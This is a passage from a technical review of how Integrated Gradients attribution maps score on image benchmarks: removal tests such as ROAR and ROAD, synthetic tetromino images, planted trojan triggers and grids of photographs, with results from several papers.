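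Exact Baseline Shapley should fail in the same way as IG, since neither method uses the data and the two fail identically on linear models. If off-distribution images are the main problem, Baseline Shapley might do worse, because its speckled images are less like real photographs than IG's dimmed ones. If Baseline Shapley scores well where IG scores badly, the cause must be the path or the gradients that IG uses.

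Methods that take correlations into account should gain more than plain smoothing does. Averaging the attributions of neighbouring pixels turns 1 and 0 into 0.5 and 0.5, and does the same to 2 and −1. Conditional Shapley gives the same result for two equal pixels, but smoothing uses no knowledge of the data. An improvement on redundant neighbours is therefore weak evidence that a method such as Greedy PIG succeeds because it handles correlation. Suppressor pixels distinguish the two approaches better. With a signal of 1 and noise of 3, smoothing turns +4 and −3 into 0.5 each, so the noise pixel gets as much credit as the pixel with the signal. Conditional Shapley gives 1.5 and −0.5, which at least puts most of the credit on the pixel with the signal.

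## How Integrated Gradients scores when pixels are removed

Much of the evidence that IG does badly on images comes from removal tests. Researchers rank the pixels by their attributions, delete or reveal them in that order, and record how the classifier's output changes. They can do this on any photograph, because they don't need to know in advance which pixels are important. But correlations between pixels also affect the result, so IG can score poorly for reasons unrelated to how well it describes the model.

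### How the tests work

A deletion test starts with the full image and replaces its pixels with those of a blank reference image, starting with the highest-ranked. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after the top $k$ of its $N$ pixels have gone, the deletion score is the average class probability over the whole process:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x^{(k)}\big).$$

A low score is good because it means the probability dropped early. An insertion test starts with the blank reference and copies in pixels from the photograph, also from the top of the ranking, so a high average is good. The two pixels in the earlier example produce 0.2 and 0.5 alone and 0.9 together. Deleting pixel 2 first leaves 0.2 and then 0, an average of 0.1, while deleting pixel 1 first gives an average of 0.25. Inserting pixel 2 first gives 0.5 and then 0.9, an average of 0.7, compared with 0.55 for the other order. Both tests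 therefore favour ranking pixel 2 first, as the Shapley value does.

The reference image can be black, uniformly grey or a blurred copy of the photograph. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) averages scores over all three, so that no method ranks first just because it suits one of them. Neither test controls for how unusual the altered images are. The probability may fall because important pixels have been removed, or because the network was not trained on photographs with thousands of pixels replaced.

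The softmax information curve, which Kapishnikov and colleagues at Google introduced in 2019, is a variant of insertion. It starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the top-ranked pixels to full sharpness. It plots the class probability, relative to that of the original photograph, against the amount of information in the partly restored image instead of the number of restored pixels. The amount of information is estimated from the image's compressed file size. This measure controls for differences in how much detail pixels carry. It probably also penalises scattered maps, since isolated sharp dots on a blurred background compress badly.

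Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, deals with the strangeness of the altered images by giving the network a chance to get used to them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, set out the procedure:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
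3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the ranking.

Removing a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs reduced the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with missing pixels rather than from a lack of information.

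Retraining also changes what a removal test measures. Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, all of which shared a common noise but only four of which contained the signal. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that had no signal. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so this ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until the four informative features began to go. They concluded that a removal test needs retraining. But the 12 features are suppressors, which the fitted model uses to cancel the shared noise, so deleting them does damage that model. A retrained model can cancel the noise by comparing the four remaining features with one another. Removal without retraining therefore correctly measures what the original model uses, while ROAR correctly measures where the data hold information on the label.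 Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, similarly describe ROAR as a check on whether features matter over the whole data set for a model to learn.

### The record from 2016 to 2021

IG beat the plain gradient in its first removal test, in 2016. Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out the top 5,000 pixels in each of 150 random photographs, a tenth of each image, in 50 steps of 100. GoogLeNet's score for the top class fell further when they followed IG's ranking than when they followed the plain gradient's. They also compared the two methods on 100 photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. IG put a larger share of its attribution inside the box in 82 of them, and the average difference was 8.4 percentage points.

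The deletion test suited IG because it filled deleted pixels with black, which was also IG's baseline. The gradient ignores a pixel's brightness, so it can rank a black pixel first even though blacking it out changes nothing, whereas IG gives that pixel zero. Sundararajan and colleagues worried instead that the score might fall only because the network had never seen such unnatural images. They found no test that fully satisfied them and relied partly on looking at the maps.

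Two years later, ROAR produced the opposite result. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods on three photo data sets: ImageNet, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). They trained five ResNet-50 networks for every combination of method, data set and percentage removed, and averaged the accuracies. The controls were a random ranking and a Sobel filter, an edge detector that doesn't use the network. The table shows the accuracy in per cent after they removed the top-ranked 90% of pixels.

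| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| IG | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| IG, squared and averaged over 15 noisy copies | 29.41 | 27.81 | 14.93 |
| Gradient, squared and averaged over 15 noisy copies | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |

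IG scored worse than random and worse than the plain gradient on all three data sets. On Birdsnap, the network lost only about six points of accuracy after 90% of the pixels were removed. The squared and averaged versions did far better than random, so the gradients must contain useful information that the raw ranking doesn't capture.

IG scored poorly partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from the most positive attribution to the most negative. When they removed the top 90%, the remaining 10% contained IG's most negative pixels. A pixel that counts strongly against a class can be just as useful to a new network as one that counts in its favour. When they squared the attributions, so that only size mattered, IG and the plain gradient did slightly better than random.

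Hooker and colleagues also ran a companion test, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest, and its results support this explanation. Networks trained on only the top tenth of pixels in IG's ranking reached 70.38% accuracy on ImageNet, 82.35% on Food 101 and 62.64% on Birdsnap, compared with 63.60%, 68.13% and 37.24% for a random tenth. Higher accuracy is better in this test, so IG did better than random by up to 25 points. It also did better than the plain gradient on all three data sets. Hooker and colleagues gave the test little weight because it separated the methods poorly. Still, together the test and the table show that both ends of IG's ranking are more informative than a random selection, and that a test which removes one end and leaves the other will make IG look worse than random.

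*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) repeated ROAR on the small images of CIFAR-10. For IG, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. The same was true of DeepSHAP, the layer-by-layer Shapley approximation, and of Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back through the network. Accuracy fell much earlier for methods that produce smoother maps. IG and DeepSHAP also scored poorly on both deletion and insertion, without retraining, on ImageNet with VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014.

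Zhang and colleagues took these results as evidence against Shapley-based attribution in general. The shared failure suggests that something other than IG's straight path is partly responsible, because DeepSHAP doesn't follow that path. But DeepSHAP is only an approximation, so exact Baseline Shapley might have scored differently.

### Scores on networks in 2026

More recent comparisons include vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and relate them through a mechanism called attention. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tests IG on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and on VGG-16, using 565 ImageNet photographs. To test IG fairly, it uses the best of four step counts, chosen on separate images. It ranks pixels by the absolute value of their attribution, so a minus sign doesn't lower a pixel's rank.

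The study removes either single pixels or patches of 39 by 39 pixels and replaces them with the average colour. The score is the class's logit averaged over the course of the removal, and lower is better. The pixel scores cover the first 20% of the removal and the patch scores cover all of it, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | ViT-B/16, pixels | ViT-B/16, patches | VGG-16, pixels | VGG-16, patches |
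|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 8.08 | 6.03 | 10.96 | 6.47 |
| IG | 7.93 | 5.71 | 11.89 | 6.44 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.02 | 5.03 | 9.24 | 5.77 |
| Grad-CAM | – | – | 12.47 | 5.64 |
| LRP-γ | 6.40 | 4.60 | 7.89 | 5.08 |
| AttnLRP | 6.12 | 4.44 | – | – |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM produces a coarse heat map from a late layer of a convolutional network. LRP-γ passes the score backwards, dividing it at each neuron among the inputs that contributed to it. AttnLRP extends this kind of rule to transformers.

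IG and the plain gradient score similarly. IG does better on the transformer, though its lead for pixels is small. It scores 7.93, just below the gradient's 95% confidence interval of 7.94 to 8.22. On VGG-16, IG does worse than the gradient when the study removes pixels and about the same when it removes patches. SmoothGrad and the LRP methods beat IG in every column where they appear.

Schinagl and colleagues compared IG with methods designed for transformers on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table shows some of their results for the predicted class on ViT-B/16 and on ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches.

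| Method | ViT-B/16, deletion | ViT-B/16, insertion | ViT-B/32, deletion | ViT-B/32, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.234 | 0.529 |
| IG | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.190 | 0.554 |
| LeGrad | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.192 | 0.550 |
| Transition Attention | 0.165 | 0.583 | 0.202 | 0.551 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.170 | 0.609 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.147 | 0.565 |

LeGrad and Transition Attention use the network's attention weights, while TIS removes sets of patches and measures the effect on the output. AHA, the paper's own method, is a second network trained to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores, so its success on these two measures is to be expected.

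Out of ten entries, IG comes ninth on both measures for ViT-B/16. For ViT-B/32 it comes fifth on deletion and seventh on insertion, and it beats LeGrad and Transition Attention on both. IG also ranks higher on deletion, fifth of nine, on a subset of 5,000 photographs that ViT-B/16 classifies with high confidence, with black fill for deletion and blur for insertion. There it beats MDA, which searches for the best ranking separately for each image and takes about 14 seconds, compared with a quarter of a second for IG.

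On these networks, IG ranks pixels about as well as the plain gradient and clearly worse than SmoothGrad and the best LRP rules. Among the transformer methods, it places between the middle and the bottom, but it scores better than Grad-CAM on both transformers when individual pixels are deleted or inserted. IG's most damaging result, scoring below a random ranking, comes from ROAR with signed attributions. Neither of the 2026 comparisons includes a random ranking.

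Schinagl and colleagues' results on ViT-B/16 show little sign that a mismatch between IG's baseline and the fill explains IG's losses. A mismatch could in principle explain some of them, because IG with a black baseline gives no credit to a black pixel, even though a test with grey fill changes that pixel. But IG's deletion score was 12% worse than LeGrad's with black fill, 13% worse with grey and 10% worse with blur.

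### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry much the same information, so the arrangement of the removed pixels can matter as much as their importance. Suppose an image consists of 3-by-3 groups of nearly identical pixels, and a network can recover a group's content from any one of its pixels. If we remove half of the pixels at random, a group loses all nine with probability $1/2^9$, or about 0.2%. If we remove the same number of pixels as whole groups, half of the groups disappear. Even after we remove 90% of the pixels at random, 61% of the groups still have at least one pixel.

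Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured this effect on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. They compared two rankings that don't depend on the network. One removes random pixels, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy in per cent.

| Share removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
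|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 |
| 30% | 72.69 | 43.84 |
| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 |
| 70% | 67.72 | 17.05 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 |

By ROAR's standard, the rectangle is by far the better attribution map, although it explains nothing. A smooth map has a similar advantage because it marks compact regions. A fair control for it would be random blocks rather than random pixels. For the same reason, comparing its score directly with that of a scattered map like IG's is unfair to the scattered map.

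ROAR can score a wrong account of the model above a correct one. Suppose an image has four pixels, each +1 or −1, and the baseline is zero. Pixel A determines the label, and pixel A′ always equals A. Pixel B is random, and B′ always equals B. The model uses only A, so IG correctly gives all the credit to A and zero to the other three. ROAR then removes half of the pixels and retrains. Under IG's ranking, it removes A and one of the three tied pixels. A′ remains in two cases out of three, and the new network can then predict the label from it with perfect accuracy. If we blur the map first, A′ receives some of A's credit, so ROAR removes both pixels and accuracy drops to 50%. The blurred map therefore scores better, although the original model never uses A′. A deletion test without retraining would have favoured IG, because setting A to zero removes the only information the original model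 uses.

Correlation between pixels can thus lower IG's score on the benchmark even when IG describes the model correctly. A model may rely on any of several correlated features, which Sundararajan and colleagues listed in 2016 as a limitation of all such attributions. The retrained network may rely on different features from the original.

Blurring also raises scores in practice. Song and colleagues tested nine kinds of map, including IG, on three image collections, removing 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. They smoothed each map slightly, either with a Gaussian blur or by giving each pixel the highest value in the 3-by-3 square around it. ROAR scores improved in 76 of the 81 comparisons with the blur and in 74 with the other filter. They also measured the raggedness of each set of masks by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Across the unsmoothed methods, this total accounted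 for between 82% and 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the data set and the share of pixels removed. Zhang and colleagues had found some evidence of the same effect in 2021. Their own method scored slightly below Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10, and smoothing its maps closed the gap.

Song and colleagues support their case with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. The blur uses only the map, so the blurred map can't contain more information about the network than the original did. If its score still improves, the score must measure something else. They illustrate this with an image of two random bits, the first of which is the label. Suppose a map marks one of the two bits at random, depending on what an explainer claims. Removing the marked bit and retraining the classifier gives an accuracy of 75%. If we replace the map with one that always marks the first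 bit, accuracy falls to 50%, the best possible ROAR score, even though the new map contains no information about the explainer's claim.

The theorem doesn't rule out that a blurred map could be a better guide to which regions the network relies on. Blurring a grainy photograph adds no information about the scene, but it can produce a better picture of it, because real scenes are smoother than grain. In the example with two bits, the new map happens to mark the bit that matters. Blurring may therefore improve the score partly because it improves the map. The random rectangle is stronger evidence of a bias, because it clearly doesn't describe the network.

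Scattered pixels have a different effect in tests without retraining. Deleting them covers the image with speckle, which ruins the original network's output whichever pixels we choose, as the fall to 0.5% accuracy showed. This should improve a scattered map's deletion result but worsen its insertion result, because the first images in the insertion sequence are isolated dots on a blank background, which the network can't recognise. Two of Schinagl and colleagues' comparisons fit this pattern: IG ranks two places higher on deletion than on insertion for ViT-B/32, and again on the 5,000 confident classifications. But it ranks ninth on both measures in the main ViT-B/16 test, and Zhang and colleagues found it weak on both for VGG-16, so speckle can't be the whole explanation.

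Changing the size of the removed pieces can also reverse the ranking of two methods. In the VGG-16 results of *Playing the Network Backward*, where lower scores are better, IG beats Grad-CAM when single pixels are removed (11.89 to 12.47) but loses when patches are removed (6.44 to 5.64). Both scores use the same attribution maps, network and photographs. They cover different stretches of the removal, which may explain some of the reversal, but adding up attributions over a patch also smooths them before the patches are ranked. SmoothGrad and LRP-γ beat IG in both cases.

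### The outline that removal leaves behind

ROAR has another weakness, which Song and colleagues credit Rong and colleagues (2022) with identifying. The removed pixels form a shape that a retrained network can use to classify the image, and this shape reveals more when the map traces the object more closely. If a map marks exactly the pixels of a heron, for example, removing them leaves a grey patch in the shape of a heron. A network trained on thousands of such patches can learn to recognise species by their silhouettes, so accuracy stays high and ROAR rates the heron's pixels as unimportant.

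This leakage may also partly explain why IG's top and bottom tenths both served so well as training data. IG multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so the pattern of removed pixels depends on the photograph, while a random pattern carries no information about it. We can't separate this effect from that of the information in the surviving pixels using Hooker and colleagues' results.

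Rong and colleagues proposed a test called ROAD, for remove and debias. It estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, instead of filling the hole with a uniform colour, so that the edge of the hole is harder to see. This reduces leakage but should make redundancy a worse problem. A single missing pixel is easier to estimate from the pixels around it than the centre of a large hole, so a scattered map removes even less information under ROAD than under ROAR.

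Song and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Under ROAD, the Gaussian blur improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons and the other filter in 76. Under ROAR, the counts were 76 and 74. Grad-CAM was an exception under ROAR, where smoothing had no consistent effect on its score. Its maps come from a coarse grid inside the network and are already smooth, so further smoothing changes them little. Song and colleagues advise researchers to report how ragged the masks are as well as the scores, and not to rank methods by ROAR or ROAD alone.

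A smooth map can still do badly in a removal test if it marks the wrong region. Grad-CAM's maps are very smooth, but it has the worst deletion and insertion scores of all ten entries on ViT-B/16. Optimising a ranking pixel by pixel is also risky, because the explainer might find fine patterns that disrupt the network and so score well by exploiting its weaknesses instead of finding the object. Schinagl and colleagues therefore train AHA on regions of the image.

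### Scores that use the size of attributions

Deletion, insertion, ROAR and ROAD use only the order in which a map ranks pixels. A map that gives three pixels 98%, 1% and 1% of the credit scores the same as one that gives them 34%, 33% and 33%, as long as the order is the same. Ignoring the sizes of the attributions matters especially for IG, because its attributions are in units of the model's score and add up to the total change in that score.

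In 2024, Walker and colleagues responded to this with the magnitude-aligned score (MAS), which uses the size of the attributions as well as their rank. Schinagl and colleagues applied MAS to four transformer methods, though not to IG, and it changed the order of the methods considerably. TIS beat MDA under ROAD (0.543 to 0.498) but lost to it under MAS (0.230 to 0.497).

Another of their measures gives some idea of how IG might perform when the attribution values matter. They scaled the attributions to lie between 0 and 1, multiplied the photograph by them, and recorded how far the class probability fell. On ViT-B/16, it fell by an average of 23% with IG, 26% with Transition Attention and 49% with MDA. The latter two methods had both beaten IG on deletion and insertion. However, this measure is also biased, because a map with nearly equal values everywhere only dims the photograph, and classifiers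 tolerate dimming well.

Zhang and colleagues used a stricter test of the attribution values in 2021. They masked random sets of pixels in 1,000 photographs, with 200 sets for each size, and checked whether the change in the output matched the sum of the attributions inside the mask. IG again scored relatively low. Because the sets were random, the smoothness of a map did not affect which pixels were masked, and the test involved no retraining, so neither solid blocks nor outlines can explain the result. However, the test gave the network speckled images, which IG never evaluates.

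## Synthetic images in which the right answer is known

If researchers put the informative pixels into an image themselves, they can compare an attribution map directly with the correct answer. They don't delete any pixels, so they don't have to choose a fill colour, test the network on images with grey holes or speckle, or replace it with a retrained one. Some scores still favour solid blocks over scattered dots, but this bias is easy to calculate when the correct map is known.

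These tests have to assume what the right answer is, because someone who draws a shape into an image knows which pixels carry information about the label, but not which pixels the trained network uses. The network might use only one corner of the shape, or use the background to cancel noise.

### Tetrominoes on three backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, varied the correlation between background pixels directly. Their images are grey, 64 by 64 pixels, and contain T-shaped or L-shaped tetrominoes, the four-block pieces familiar from Tetris. Each image is a weighted sum,

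$$x = \alpha\cdot\text{shape} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{background},$$

where both parts have first been scaled to the same overall strength. There are three kinds of background:

- White: independent random noise in every pixel.
- Correlated: the same noise after a wide blur (a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 pixels), which looks like soft clouds.
- Natural: ImageNet photographs in shades of grey.

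The correlated background creates suppressor pixels. A pixel just outside the T carries no information about the class, but its value is close to that of the noise underneath the T, so a network can subtract it from a pixel inside the T to reduce the noise, as in the earlier two-pixel example.

The networks had to solve four tasks. In the linear task, either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right is added to the background. The multiplicative task uses the same positions, but the shape scales the background. In the moving task, a smaller T or L appears anywhere in the image, rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees. In the XOR task, both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether both differ from the background in the same direction.

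Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each combination of task and background, and used 5% for testing. They trained a fully connected network and a small convolutional network on every task, and a linear classifier on the linear task. They chose the weight $\alpha$ so that average test accuracy was at least 80%. Each cell in the table gives this weight, followed by the convolutional network's accuracy.

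| Task | White | Correlated | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.03, 90.1% | 0.02, 99.9% | 0.1, 93.9% |
| Multiplicative | 0.64, 100% | 0.04, 98.5% | 0.3, 91.3% |
| Moving | 0.575, 100% | 0.375, 100% | 0.6, 99.9% |
| XOR | 0.1, 100% | 0.1, 100% | 0.2, 100% |

The results on the linear task suggest that the networks do use suppressors. The network was almost always right on backgrounds of correlated (blurred) noise, even though the shape was fainter there than on white noise. Blurred noise is easy to cancel because the noise in one pixel can be estimated from its neighbours, whereas white noise is independent from pixel to pixel.

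Clark and colleagues then applied 16 attribution methods, including IG with a baseline of zero, to test images that the networks had classified correctly. They ignored the signs of the attributions and compared the maps with the correct pixels in three ways:

- Precision: if the shapes cover $k$ pixels, the share of the map's top $k$ pixels that lie on them.
- Earth mover's score: the map is treated as piles of earth, and the score depends on how far the earth must travel to cover the correct pixels evenly. A perfect map scores 1.
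- Importance mass accuracy: the share of all attribution that lies on the correct pixels.

For the linear and multiplicative tasks, the correct pixels include the positions of both shapes, since a missing T is as informative as a present L. Two shapes of 256 pixels each cover an eighth of the image, so a map that gives every pixel equal importance has an importance mass accuracy of about 0.125, or slightly more because the shapes have soft edges. This score doesn't penalise a map for marking only part of a shape, which is fair if the network uses only that part.

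### Correlation lowers most methods' scores

Clark and colleagues published the scores as boxplots, without a table of values for IG or any other method. Within most combinations of task and network, the methods scored about the same. Most scored lower on correlated backgrounds than on white ones, and their scores varied more from image to image.

This drop also appeared in methods based on the Shapley value, three of which (DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and Shapley Value Sampling) scored very similarly in most cases. Shapley Value Sampling is the most relevant comparison because it estimates Baseline Shapley by adding pixels in random order, starting from the same zero baseline as IG. If the correlation hypothesis is right, both methods should do worse on correlated backgrounds, and the results suggest that they do.

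Clark and colleagues also tested four maps that don't depend on the network: the Sobel and Laplace edge detectors, random values, and the image itself. On the moving task with correlated backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat every attribution method applied to the fully connected network, including IG, and nearly every method applied to the convolutional one. It also beat nearly all of them on the XOR task with correlated backgrounds. These tasks were easy for an edge detector because the backgrounds were blurred noise, which has no sharp edges, so the only sharp edges in the image belonged to the shapes.

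Correlation may not explain all of the drop. The drop was clearest on the moving task, where the weight of the shape also fell, from 0.575 to 0.375. IG would tend to assign less credit to a fainter shape even on the same background. The XOR task is a fairer comparison because the weight and the accuracy were the same on both backgrounds.

The quality of the maps also depended on the network. On the moving task, the convolutional network's maps were much better than the fully connected network's, although both networks classified well. On the XOR and multiplicative tasks, the fully connected network had relatively better maps. A low score can therefore result from how a network solved the task rather than from a fault in the attribution method.

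A follow-up paper, *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), describes a prototype website that automatically scores new attribution methods submitted by researchers. The site keeps the test images and correct answers hidden. It is meant to combine the tetromino images with two other collections, one of brain scans with artificial lesions and one of 8-by-8-pixel images in which a distracting pattern overlaps the signal. The paper reports no new scores for IG.

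### A correction that uses the training images

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, tried to remove the credit that suppressors receive. Their method, PatternLocal, applies Haufe and colleagues' covariance correction for linear models near a single image:

1. Fit a linear model that imitates the network on altered versions of the image. This is what LIME, an established attribution method, does.
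2. Run the linear model on real training images, giving more weight to those that resemble the image in question. Call its output $\tilde y$.
3. Give each pixel the attribution $\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,\tilde y)\,/\,(\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y)+\lambda)$, where the constant $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable when few training images are similar.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with three pixels. Two of them contain a signal and shared noise, $x_1 = s_1 + d$ and $x_2 = s_2 - d$, and the third contains only the noise, $x_3 = d$. The class is the sign of $s_1s_2$, and a perfect classifier computes

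$$(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2 .$$

For an image with signals of 2 and 1, the gradient is (1, 2, 1), so a method based on the gradient at the image gives credit to the noise pixel. The imitating model, leaving out a constant, is

$$\tilde y = x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 = s_1 + 2s_2 .$$

The noise cancels out, so the covariance of $\tilde y$ with the noise pixel is zero. If each signal has a variance of 1, the covariances of $\tilde y$ with the other two pixels are 1 and 2.

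The cancellation is exact only if all training images have equal weight. Among images with nearly the same $x_1$, a larger $d$ means a smaller $s_1$, so giving similar images more weight correlates the noise with the signal again. The paper's proof doesn't account for this, but in its simulation the noise pixel's attribution was close to zero.

On the tetromino images, PatternLocal clearly beat IG and the other attribution methods in the XOR and moving tasks. But on the moving task with correlated backgrounds, it was no better than the edge detectors, and sometimes worse. Gjølbye and colleagues also ran an experiment that tests the correlation hypothesis. Using 8-by-8 XOR images, they kept the weight of the shapes at 0.2 and gradually changed the background from white noise to correlated noise. Every other method got worse as the correlated share grew, while PatternLocal stayed about the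 same. This is better evidence that correlation itself does harm than the original comparison on the moving task, because the shapes did not become fainter.

PatternLocal had an advantage in these tests. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method on validation images by minimising the distance between its maps and the correct ones, which a user wouldn't have outside a benchmark. They could adjust four settings for PatternLocal, but only the number of steps and the integration rule for IG.

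The brain scans gave a less favourable result. The images are slices from scans of healthy adults, with three to five artificial lesions added to each, and a convolutional network classifies the lesions as round or irregular. Brain tissue around a lesion can act as a suppressor by showing what the tissue underneath probably looks like. The table gives the earth mover's distance and the share of attribution outside the lesions, and lower is better for both. The last two columns count only the parts of a map with an importance above 0.9, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

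| Method | Distance, whole map | Share outside, whole map | Distance, top parts | Share outside, top parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.102 | 0.898 | 0.158 | 0.554 |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |

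Over the whole map, IG had the best scores of the nine methods tested, and PatternLocal did worse than the edge detectors. Gjølbye and colleagues consider it more realistic to score only the top parts of the map, because people look mainly at the brightest areas. On those parts, PatternLocal had the smallest distance, but IG placed 46% of the remaining attribution on lesions, compared with 17% for PatternLocal. IG's share varied greatly between images, as we would expect if only a few pixels passed the threshold and fell either on a lesion or outside it. PatternLocal was also at a disadvantage because it worked with groups of neighbouring pixels that didn't match the outlines of the lesions.

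The method is also hard to extend to ordinary photographs because it compares the same position across many training images. That makes sense for brain scans taken from a standard angle, but in dog photographs the same position might show an ear in one image and grass in another.

### Is it wrong to credit a suppressor?

A network trained on correlated backgrounds uses the background. Changing the suppressor pixels would change its output, so an attribution map that marks them describes the network accurately. On this view, the tetromino benchmark penalises IG for correctly marking pixels that the network uses.

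*EXACT* accepts that suppressors can help a model but argues that highlighting them misleads people. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark and colleagues give the same warning about medical diagnosis. They want attributions to identify features related to what the model predicts, and they doubt that removal tests, which reward attributions for crediting suppressors, can replace a known answer.

This reply is convincing as a warning to users, but it doesn't show that IG describes the network wrongly. A low benchmark score means we can't use the map to tell where the information is.

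The definition of an important pixel is also not entirely clear. Clark and colleagues count a pixel as important if it is statistically associated with the label or if they built the association into the data. But in the XOR task, a pixel on the T is informative only when we also know the brightness of the L, just as a suppressor is useful only together with another pixel. The difference in this task is that Clark and colleagues drew the T pixel as part of a shape and the suppressor as part of the background.

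With PatternLocal, Gjølbye and colleagues try to satisfy both sides. They calculate covariances with the output of the model that imitates the network, not with the true label, because using the label would explain the task instead of the network. But using covariances can also give credit to a pixel that the network ignores. If the network uses only one of two identical pixels, both have the same covariance with its output and receive the same attribution. For anyone who wants to know what the network uses, this mistake may be more serious than crediting a suppressor.

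### Planted triggers

Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by planting a feature that they know the network uses. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, did this with trojans, hidden faults that make a network give a particular wrong answer when its input contains a trigger. They fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet after pasting small pictures into a few training photographs and changing the labels. Afterwards, the network usually classified photographs with a smiley face pasted in as "bullfrog", and those with a clownfish pasted in as "albatross". The four triggers of this kind worked in 92% to 98% of validation images.

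They then tested 16 attribution methods on 100 photographs containing triggers, using both the ResNet50 and a VGG-19, an older convolutional network. For each map, they calculated the pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere, and compared it with the correlation for an edge detector.

Only occlusion, which slides a blank square across the image and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. IG did not beat it even on average, but five other methods did by a small margin: the plain gradient, LIME, Shapley Value Sampling and two methods that blank out or shuffle features.

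This is a bad result for IG, and suppressors probably don't explain it. Casper and colleagues pasted the triggers over the original pixels at random positions, so the surrounding photograph gave the network almost no information about noise inside the trigger.

The score itself may explain part of the result. A trigger measures 64 by 64 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, about 8% of the area. A map that marks only a random tenth of the trigger's pixels has a correlation of just 0.30 with the mask, even though every mark is correct. The correlation rises to 0.67 for a map that marks the whole trigger and an equally large area beside it, so that half of what it marks is wrong. Occlusion produces solid areas of this kind.

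The correlation also depends on the signs of the attributions. It is zero if half the attributions on the trigger are positive and half are negative, and all are equally large. Casper and colleagues used the Captum library, where the plain gradient returns absolute values by default and IG returns signed ones. This may be why the plain gradient beat the edge detector on average and IG did not.

Shapley Value Sampling also returns signed values, so its better result could mean that Baseline Shapley finds triggers more reliably than IG. But Casper and colleagues don't say whether they grouped the pixels to save computation, and grouping would have made the maps more solid.

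### Grids of photographs

A third approach uses ordinary photographs and changes how the network is connected. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, took ImageNet photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence and arranged them in two-by-two grids. In the first test, which earlier researchers had introduced, the four photographs show different classes. The attribution map for one of these classes is scored by the share of its positive attribution that falls on the photograph of that class. A map that spreads attribution evenly scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1.

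When Rao and colleagues applied IG to the pixels of these grids, positive attributions were nearly as common on the wrong photographs as on the right one. They then calculated IG with the values of the network's last convolutional layer as the inputs, and enlarged the resulting coarse map to the size of the image. This time IG located the right photograph very well, about as well as Grad-CAM did from the same layer. Much of Grad-CAM's usual advantage therefore comes from the layer people apply it to.

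A low score on these grids doesn't always mean the attribution method is wrong. If a grid contains two breeds of dog, the network may use features of the second dog as evidence for the first breed. Rao and colleagues therefore designed a stricter test in which the network processes each photograph separately and has a separate final classifier for each position. The output for the top left photograph then can't depend on the other three. Blanking out pixels doesn't guarantee this, because the shape and position of the blank patch can still affect the network.

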